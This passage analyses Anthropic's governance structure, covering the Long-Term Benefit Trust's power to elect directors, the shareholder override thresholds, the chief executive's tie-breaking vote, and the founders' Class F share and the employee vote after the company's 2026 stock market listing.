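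The September 2026 charter seems even stricter. According to loops, it has no provision letting the other shareholders override the trust. Anthropic can convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes.

These readings are hard to reconcile with the lawyers' description of an override that needs no consent from the trustees. Most likely, the override works mainly through the trust agreement. Shareholders could leave the Class T share where it is and use the agreement to replace the trustees who control it. The new trustees could then elect different directors or consent to a change in the charter. Neither reader had seen the trust agreement, and the writer of the 2024 post admits they might miss a well-hidden loophole.

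| Rule | Where it is | What outsiders could read by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing the trust's directors | Charter | The full text |
| Notice of major steps | Charter | The full text |
| Chief executive's casting vote | Charter | The full text |
| Choosing trustees | Trust agreement | A summary |
| Enforcing the trustees' duties | Trust agreement | A summary |
| Overriding the trustees | Trust agreement, with thresholds in the charter | The thresholds and a summary |
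| Who counts as a founder | Voting agreement | Nothing |
| Investors' special consent rights | Investors' rights agreement | Nothing |

The charter implies that the trust is a party to the unpublished voting agreement, and loops points out that this agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

Under earlier versions of the charter, some matters listed in the investors' rights agreement needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61 percent of all directors. The trust's directors would have fallen just short of that threshold on their own, with three of five seats (60 percent) or four of seven (57 percent). The September 2026 charter dropped this rule, but the agreement may still give the investors' director some powers.

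### The case for the override

Trustees who elect their own successors could stay in control for decades, however they used their power. For part of 2026 the trust had only three members. If the trust decides by simple majority, which Anthropic has not confirmed, two people could have chosen most of the board of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May. A shareholder override offers a remedy if trustees become reckless or corrupt, or are bad at the job.

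Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who studied Ben & Jerry's, calls the override a "kill switch" and thinks it makes the arrangement workable. He told Gioino that guardians do not want shareholders to remove them, so he expects them to back off when investors strongly object. He said they can still push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far." Unilever had no such power over the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

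A formal override may also make informal pressure less likely. Shareholders have less reason to threaten the company's survival if they can win a vote, which OpenAI's investors could not do in November 2023. But an override would not help much in a fast-moving crisis, because assembling 85 percent of the votes takes time, and employees can threaten to leave within a weekend, as OpenAI's did.

The critic who wrote the 2024 post later softened their view. They had worried that letting shareholders enforce the trust agreement gave investors a way around the trust. Someone independent then told them that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. The critic had not verified this. They also could not find out who held the voting shares, but tentatively concluded that the thresholds were "super reasonable".

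### The case against it

The trust matters most when the interests of the public and the shareholders diverge sharply, which is also when shareholders are most likely to unite against it. Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a model for a year because it seems dangerous, and the delay would cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent. At a valuation of $965 billion, a shareholder with 2 percent would lose about $1.9 billion. A loss of that size might bring 85 percent of the votes together, which a quarrel over a charitable donation would never do.

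The founders can use their votes to protect the trustees from impatient investors. But the founders also run Anthropic, so they are among the people the trust oversees, and the thresholds don't protect the trustees when founders and investors want the same thing.

Shareholders may never need to hold the vote, because trustees who expect to lose will avoid provoking one. Outsiders will then see a trust that never disagrees with the company. Fried counts this restraint as an advantage, but someone who worries more about a dangerous model than about overreaching trustees will see it as the main defect. Nobody has publicly tried to use the override, so there is no evidence yet to settle the matter. Fried accepts that the structure is untested, and suggests that 10 or 15 years of success might persuade other companies to copy it.

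Defenders can reply that the shareholders with the strongest commercial interests cannot vote. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told *Time* magazine in 2024 that Amazon, Google and the investors in the Series B round held no voting shares. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought much of the Series B stock before it collapsed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes the main holders of its non-voting Class N stock as "strategic business partners".

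This is a good answer to the fear that a cloud provider could dismiss the trustees, but it could also let the owners of barely half the company override the trust. If 40 of a company's 100 shares carry no votes, 85 percent of the votes is only 51 shares.

The group of shareholders who vote can also change. The board can decide by a simple majority to issue more of the stock that the charter authorizes. If the founders held 40 of 100 votes and the company issued 200 new voting shares to investors, the founders' share would fall to about 13 percent, and they could no longer block the combined vote by themselves. A stock market listing brings in many new voters, and Anthropic's plans for one included a special share for the founders.

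Anthropic could have limited the override without abolishing it, for example by delaying any change until six months after the vote and requiring a public statement of the reasons. Shareholders could still have removed trustees who abused their position, but it would have been harder to do so in time to release a particular model. The published summaries mention no such delay.

### The trust's record

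The trust was slow to use its powers. According to the 2024 post, it was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, from the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Two of the five original trustees had already left by then. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

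The trust had no obligation to fill each seat as soon as it could, and a careful search can take months, but these reasons justify a gap of a few months better than one of seventeen months. Until April 2026, the trust was not fully using its right to appoint a majority of directors, and outside observers could not tell whether the trustees were content with the existing directors or unable to agree on new ones.

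Anthropic enlarged its board to seven seats, four of which the trust fills. On April 14, 2026, it announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, who has run the drug maker Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. The trust's other three appointees were apparently Kreps, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, and loops infers by elimination that the trust did.

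The majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on May 22, and loops presumed the reason was a conflict of interest. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the record later that year and asked whether the trust really elected most of the board. His answer was "Kinda." Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7.

The trust's membership changed repeatedly in 2026. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining, while the original trustees Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

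That left three trustees: Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Neil Buddy Shah, a health charity executive who chairs the trust and is its only remaining original member. Kingston thought this group was well suited to questions of foreign policy and economic disruption, but less suited to the danger of losing control of AI. In October, Stubbs, a physicist, filled one of the two vacant seats.

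Cuéllar's move raises a question about the trustees' independence, because a trustee who holds no shares may still hope for a well-paid job at the company. There is no sign that this influenced Cuéllar, but Joseph Danzansky also took a job at Giant Food after holding its tie-breaking share. Requiring trustees to wait two years before joining Anthropic would remove most of the doubt, though it might put off some good candidates.

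### How an empty seat gives the chief executive the deciding vote

The vacancy on the board mattered because the charter gives the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an additional vote if the directors split evenly. He has this vote only while he is also a director, and he cannot use it on matters where he has a conflict of interest.

On October 7 the board had six members. The trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Common stockholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the trust's directors all opposed a plan to release a new model and the other three supported it, the vote would split three to three.

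| Situation | For release | Against release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 3 | 4 | The plan fails |
| One of the trust's seats empty | 3, plus the chief executive's extra vote | 3 | The plan passes |
| One of the trust's seats empty, and the chief executive has a conflict | 3 | 3 | The plan fails |

One empty seat is thus enough to reverse the result. The same can happen with a full board if one of the trust's directors misses the meeting. But directors do not always vote in blocs. They owe duties to the company, not to whoever elected them, and if one changed sides, that would settle the matter without the extra vote.

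The condition on conflicts protects the trust less than it might seem to. Amodei clearly has a conflict if the motion is to dismiss him, so he could not use the extra vote, but he would not need it because a 3–3 vote defeats the motion. A fourth director from the trust could have supplied the majority to remove him. The condition does more to stop him from using the extra vote to break a tie in his own favour, such as on a pay rise.

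Other cases are less clear. Amodei might have a conflict in a vote on dismissing his sister, or on selling a company in which he owns a large stake. If the directors disagreed about whether he had a conflict, they would have to settle whether he had an extra vote before returning to the original question. OpenAI's 2019 rule on directors' conflicts left the same point open.

The rule may also have a loophole that lets two votes against and one abstention block a plan that three votes against could not. With six directors present, a motion needs four votes by default. If one of the trust's three directors abstained from the vote on the release, the count would be 3–2. On a literal reading that is not a tie, so the chief executive would have no extra vote and the plan would fail one vote short. A court might reject such a literal reading, and Anthropic's bylaws might set a different voting rule.

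The trustees can restore their majority at any time by electing a fourth director. They might have time for this in an ordinary dispute, but if the five-day notice period still applied to a sale of control, they would have less than a week to find someone willing and free of conflicts. They could prepare by keeping a candidate ready. Anthropic could also have solved the problem in its charter by letting the trust's remaining directors share the vote of any seat the trust had not yet filled, since Delaware allows a charter to give directors unequal votes.

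## Anthropic's tie-breaking rules as a public company, from October 2026

Anthropic changed its charter again when it sold shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to choose most of the directors. The co-founders gained a majority of the votes on almost all other shareholder decisions, and employees gained a vote in one kind of dispute between the trust and the board.

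Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Press reports valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, although Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic goes public* that the figure depends on which shares one counts.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and it sold only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
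|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
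| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of four directors | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so they can fill all three seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this percentage stays the same however many Class A shares exist. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, would lose his majority at Meta if the company issued enough new Class A stock.

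| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| One | The trust | The trust, but a board committee can send the choice to an employee vote |
| Two | Common shareholders | The general vote, which the founders can decide |
| One | Investors with preferred stock | The general vote, which the founders can decide |

Outside investors thus lost the one board seat they had controlled. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital still held it in late October, but the founders can now decide whether she stays.

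Some of the largest owners hold only Class N stock, which has no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 percent, all of it Class N. Google and six other technology companies also bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. Class N shares generally convert to Class A if the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, which gives the buyer a general vote that the seller did not have.

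Several of these partners supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them leverage that their shares do not. For example, the contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw on promised financing. The listing reduced this leverage somewhat by replacing some of the promised financing with cash. Google paid about $10 billion for new shares, and the further financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, and about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year from October 2026. It could pay those bills even if its partners stopped lending during a dispute, but it would still need their chips.

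### When the founders agree and when they do not

The Class F share belongs to a company called the Founder LLC. Its seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, so four of them can control the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which lawyers call mirrored voting. Suppose a proposal goes to the general vote, all Class A holders vote, and 60 percent of their votes are in favour. They contribute 49.9 × 0.6 = 29.94 percentage points for the proposal and 19.96 against. The founders' 50.1 points then decide the result as follows.

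| What the founders do | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more support the proposal | 80.04% | 19.96% | Passes |
| Four or more oppose it | 29.94% | 70.06% | Fails |
| No four agree, so their votes mirror Class A | 60% | 40% | Passes |

Four founders can defeat a proposal even if all other Class A shareholders vote for it. When the founders split, the other shareholders' votes matter, so each group of founders has a reason to campaign for their support.

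Mirroring prevents a disagreement among the seven founders from blocking charter amendments. Some decisions, such as amending a Delaware charter, need a majority of all the votes that exist, not just those cast. If the Class F share abstained whenever the founders disagreed, 50.1 percent of the votes would be absent, and no amendment could pass even with every Class A holder in favour. Abstention would not have changed the result in the example, where the proposal would still have won by 29.94 percent of all votes to 19.96 percent.

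The seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no vote only if someone abstains, which could leave a 3–3 split. They could also fail to reach a majority when choosing among several candidates for a board seat. If one founder left, the remaining six could tie even if all of them voted.

An eighth member of the Founder LLC would have made ties possible from the start. Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, is not a member. The prospectus says people often call him a co-founder, and a spokesperson said it was "still fair" to do so, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Anthropic has not linked his absence to the risk of ties. Elsewhere, the prospectus does not count him among the co-founders, so he apparently qualifies for Class E stock and would vote with the employees.

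Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, it has about 18 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold more than a third of these as shares that carry no general vote, so the founders' 1.7 billion shares would be at least 14 percent of Class A. If the founders' shares count when the Class F votes mirror Class A, three founders voting together would have about 6 percent of the votes, enough to decide a close contest.

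Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That would shrink their Class A vote but not their say over the Class F share, which they could keep even after giving away 98 percent. They would also have less money to lose from a safety delay. A founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a delay that cut the price by 10 percent would cost that founder $2 billion before the gift and $400 million after it. But giving away shares does not always mean giving up their votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

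### How the founders' control ends

The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the number of people needed to control it falls as founders leave. With five left, three would be a majority. With three left, two would be a majority and could outvote every other shareholder of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

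The founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch article. They are not required to do so, and their control could last for decades if at least three founders stay and none of them wants to give it up.

Dina reports that each founder may name confidential successors in ranked order. Lichtenberg describes the sunset test as whether three "of the seven founders" remain, which suggests that successors don't count towards the three. If they did, the founders could postpone the sunset indefinitely by choosing younger people, and shareholders would not know in advance who might control the company.

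SpaceX's rule is much weaker, because its Class B holders elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists. Anthropic's sunset depends on founders leaving, so each departure would reduce the remaining founders' protection, and a competitor that hired five of the seven could end the founders' control without buying a share. Thinking Machines lost three of its original six founders in less than a year.

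### The employee vote

The trust can appoint and remove three of its four directors freely. For the fourth, whom the prospectus calls the "designated" director, 凤凰网 describes an extra procedure:

1. The trust chooses someone for the designated seat, or decides to remove that director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct.
2. The nominating committee of Anthropic's board approves the decision or refuses to.
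3. If it refuses, the question goes to a vote of the company's employees.

The voters are presumably the holders of Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to all its employees except the co-founders and which carries votes only on limited matters. 凤凰网 does not state the required majority or a deadline for the vote.

Both details could decide a dispute. Suppose 5,000 employees have one vote each and 3,000 vote, 1,700 for the committee and 1,300 for the trust. The committee has 57 percent of the votes cast but 34 percent of the possible votes. If the rule requires a majority of all employees, neither side wins, and the result depends on whether the committee's refusal or the trust's decision stands by default. Without a deadline, the committee could leave a seat empty for months by delaying the ballot.

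The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but its majority depends on the designated director, whom it cannot freely replace. Suppose the three directors whom the trust can replace freely want to delay a powerful model, and the three whom the founders elect want to release it. The designated director breaks the tie, as the fifth director did at Giant Food. If that director supports the release, it passes by four votes to three. The trust can then try to remove the director, but if the committee refuses and the employees agree with it, the director stays and the trust cannot get a majority for the delay.

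Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This is true of the designated seat, in the sense that the founders can reject a candidate, but they cannot fill the seat themselves, and the trust can then propose someone else. If the committee and the employees reject every candidate, the seat stays empty and the board has six members, three chosen by each side. The procedure works best when both sides would rather compromise than leave the seat empty.

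The trust can avoid the vote by removing the director for cause, but the two sides might then disagree about what counts as cause. Ben & Jerry's and its former directors have a similar disagreement about what counts as removal.

### Daniela Amodei's seat and the employees' independence

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs its board and sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge one of the trust's choices of director. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, explains that Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" and that Anthropic is one because the trust can choose most of its directors. The exemption allowed Anthropic to put an executive on the committee.

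She has a clear stake in such a dispute because she runs the company with her brother, and a new director could cast the deciding vote to dismiss either of them. She also owes her seat to the founders' share. However, one member does not necessarily control a committee. Delaware boards normally choose committee members by majority vote, so four trust-elected directors voting together could replace her on it. They would need the designated director on their side to do so, and the committee's power matters most when that director does not side with them.

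Zinner reports that the committee also gets advance notice when the trustees appoint a new trustee. The committee cannot block the appointment, but management can use the notice to raise objections before the trustees vote.

Managers hire employees, set their pay and can dismiss them, so a researcher may hesitate to support the trust against the chief executive. If managers expected a vote, they could also influence who was eligible by hiring and dismissing people. Many employees own Class A shares and would lose money if a new director delayed an important product. A secret ballot counted by an outside firm would protect employees from retaliation but would not remove that conflict of interest.

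There is still a good argument for asking employees, who know more about Anthropic's models than outside shareholders do. Leading researchers can also find other jobs, so they can risk disagreeing with their managers. 凤凰网 compares the rule to the 2023 revolt at OpenAI and suggests that Anthropic has turned that kind of employee power into a formal institution. OpenAI's staff signed their letter within days and with little information, whereas a vote could give both sides time to make their case. But Anthropic's employees vote on one director, not on who should be chief executive, and they can still threaten to leave over anything else.

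### Whether the older rules survived

Before the listing, the chief executive had a casting vote when the board tied. The charter containing this rule was due to change at the listing, as loops had predicted in early October. 凤凰网 and KSL do not mention a casting vote in their descriptions of the new rules, so that rule may or may not have survived.

Whether Dario Amodei still has the casting vote would matter as soon as the board tied. In late October the board still had one vacancy, in one of the trust's seats. If he still has the casting vote, the founders' side wins a 3–3 split while any trust seat is empty, and gains from rejecting candidates for the designated seat. If he has lost it, a tied motion fails.

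A 3–3 board vote on approving a model's release would stop it if managers need the board's approval, but if they can release the model unless the board objects, a 3–3 vote on an objection would let them go ahead. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule in the prospectus that leaves release decisions to the board. The prospectus does deny the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. The trustees can therefore influence a release through the directors they choose or by giving advice, but cannot order a delay.

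The trustees can also tie when they appoint new trustees, which they do by majority vote. Zinner reports that one of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. If the four trustees split 2–2 over whom to appoint, the position stays vacant. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, so the same disagreement may recur when a term ends.

Shareholders' power to override the trust seems to have survived in some form. 凤凰网 reports that the trust will continue after the founders' control ends, until 85 percent of ordinary shareholders vote to abolish it or the trust withdraws with the board's approval. Before the listing, shareholders could also override the trust through three separate votes, two of them by holders of preferred stock. Those holders have no separate role in the listed company's structure, so that route has probably been removed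 or changed.

It is less clear how the 85 percent threshold works while the founders have the Class F share. If only Class A votes count, holders of just over 15 percent of Class A can protect the trust from an override. The founders hold nearly that much now, on the estimate above, but will control far less if they keep their pledges and the recipients vote independently. If the whole general vote counts, the founders can block an override with the Class F share alone. To pass one, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes, which would add 34.9 percentage points to their own 50.1.

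### What happens if a special share disappears

The founders' share and the trust's share can end at different times, and each combination leaves someone different in charge of the board.

| Class F share | Class T share | Who elects the trust's four seats | Who elects the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | The trust, subject to the rule on the designated seat | The founders |
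| Ended | In force | The trust, subject to the rule on the designated seat | Class A holders |
| In force | Ended | The founders, apparently | The founders |
| Ended | Ended | Class A holders | Class A holders |

The third row follows from the wording on the cover of the prospectus, where Anthropic gives the Class F share 50.1 percent of the vote for all directors "other than the Class T directors". Without a Class T share there would be no Class T directors, so the founders could elect the whole board unless another provision of the charter prevents it. Founders who wanted to protect the mission could use their votes to defend the trust, but they would gain a great deal from an override if they fell out with the trustees.

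When the Class F share ends, the board will become staggered. Its directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, with one group standing for election each year. A board of seven would have groups of two, two and three.

If both special shares had ended, a buyer could acquire 51 percent of the Class A votes. If every seat were up for election each year, the buyer could then replace all seven directors at the next meeting. On a staggered board, the first election would fill only two or three seats, and the buyer would need to win the next one too to reach a majority of four. The buyer could not easily remove the other directors early, because under the Delaware Code shareholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise.

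If the trust still held its share, the same buyer could win at most three seats. Staggering would therefore matter most after both special shares had gone, when the company would have no other structural defence against a hostile buyer, though the delay would also protect a careless board. Reuters connects the rule to Anthropic's fear that dangerous people could gain control of powerful AI. It also notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century, because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders.

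Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone uncommitted to its mission acquires the Class T share. The directors that person chose would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions impose only the lenient balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, and they do not ensure that the directors care about the mission.

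### Supporters and critics

By early December 2026 Anthropic had been a public company for little more than two weeks, and nobody had reported a split among the founders, an employee vote or an attempt to override the trust. The staggered board cannot take effect while the founders' share exists. Only the trust's power to elect directors has been used much, mostly before the listing.

Anthropic defends its seven founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders say the company may move more slowly to make its systems safer, even if this puts it at a competitive disadvantage. They cite a model that Anthropic at first held back from wide release because of its cyberattack abilities. Investors who disliked such a decision could sell their shares but could not elect directors to reverse it.

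Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic had stated plainly in its prospectus that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. Anthropic had expected a price of $70 to $78 a share but got $83, and the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. This is weak evidence that investors like the structure, because they may have expected the company's growth to outweigh its drawbacks.

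Wise objects that public shareholders have to take the founders' fitness on faith. Vonk thinks that the structure protects the mission from investors, but that it leaves decisions about a widely used system to seven founders and five trustees, overseen only by governments. This is slightly overstated, because shareholders with a large enough stake can still sue over the balancing duty, though that duty is lenient.

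The critics also disagree about who holds power. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for the foreseeable future and the trust to take over once enough of them leave. He doubts the trust is ready, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. A specialist in AI risk could fill the vacancy, but the other trustees could still outvote that person.

Frazier calls the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five trustees. He notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thinks could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees who share the founders' outlook will rarely cause a deadlock, but they may be slow to notice when the founders are wrong. If the trustees disagree with the founders,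 the nominating committee and the employees can deny the trustees the fourth director they need to win a vote.
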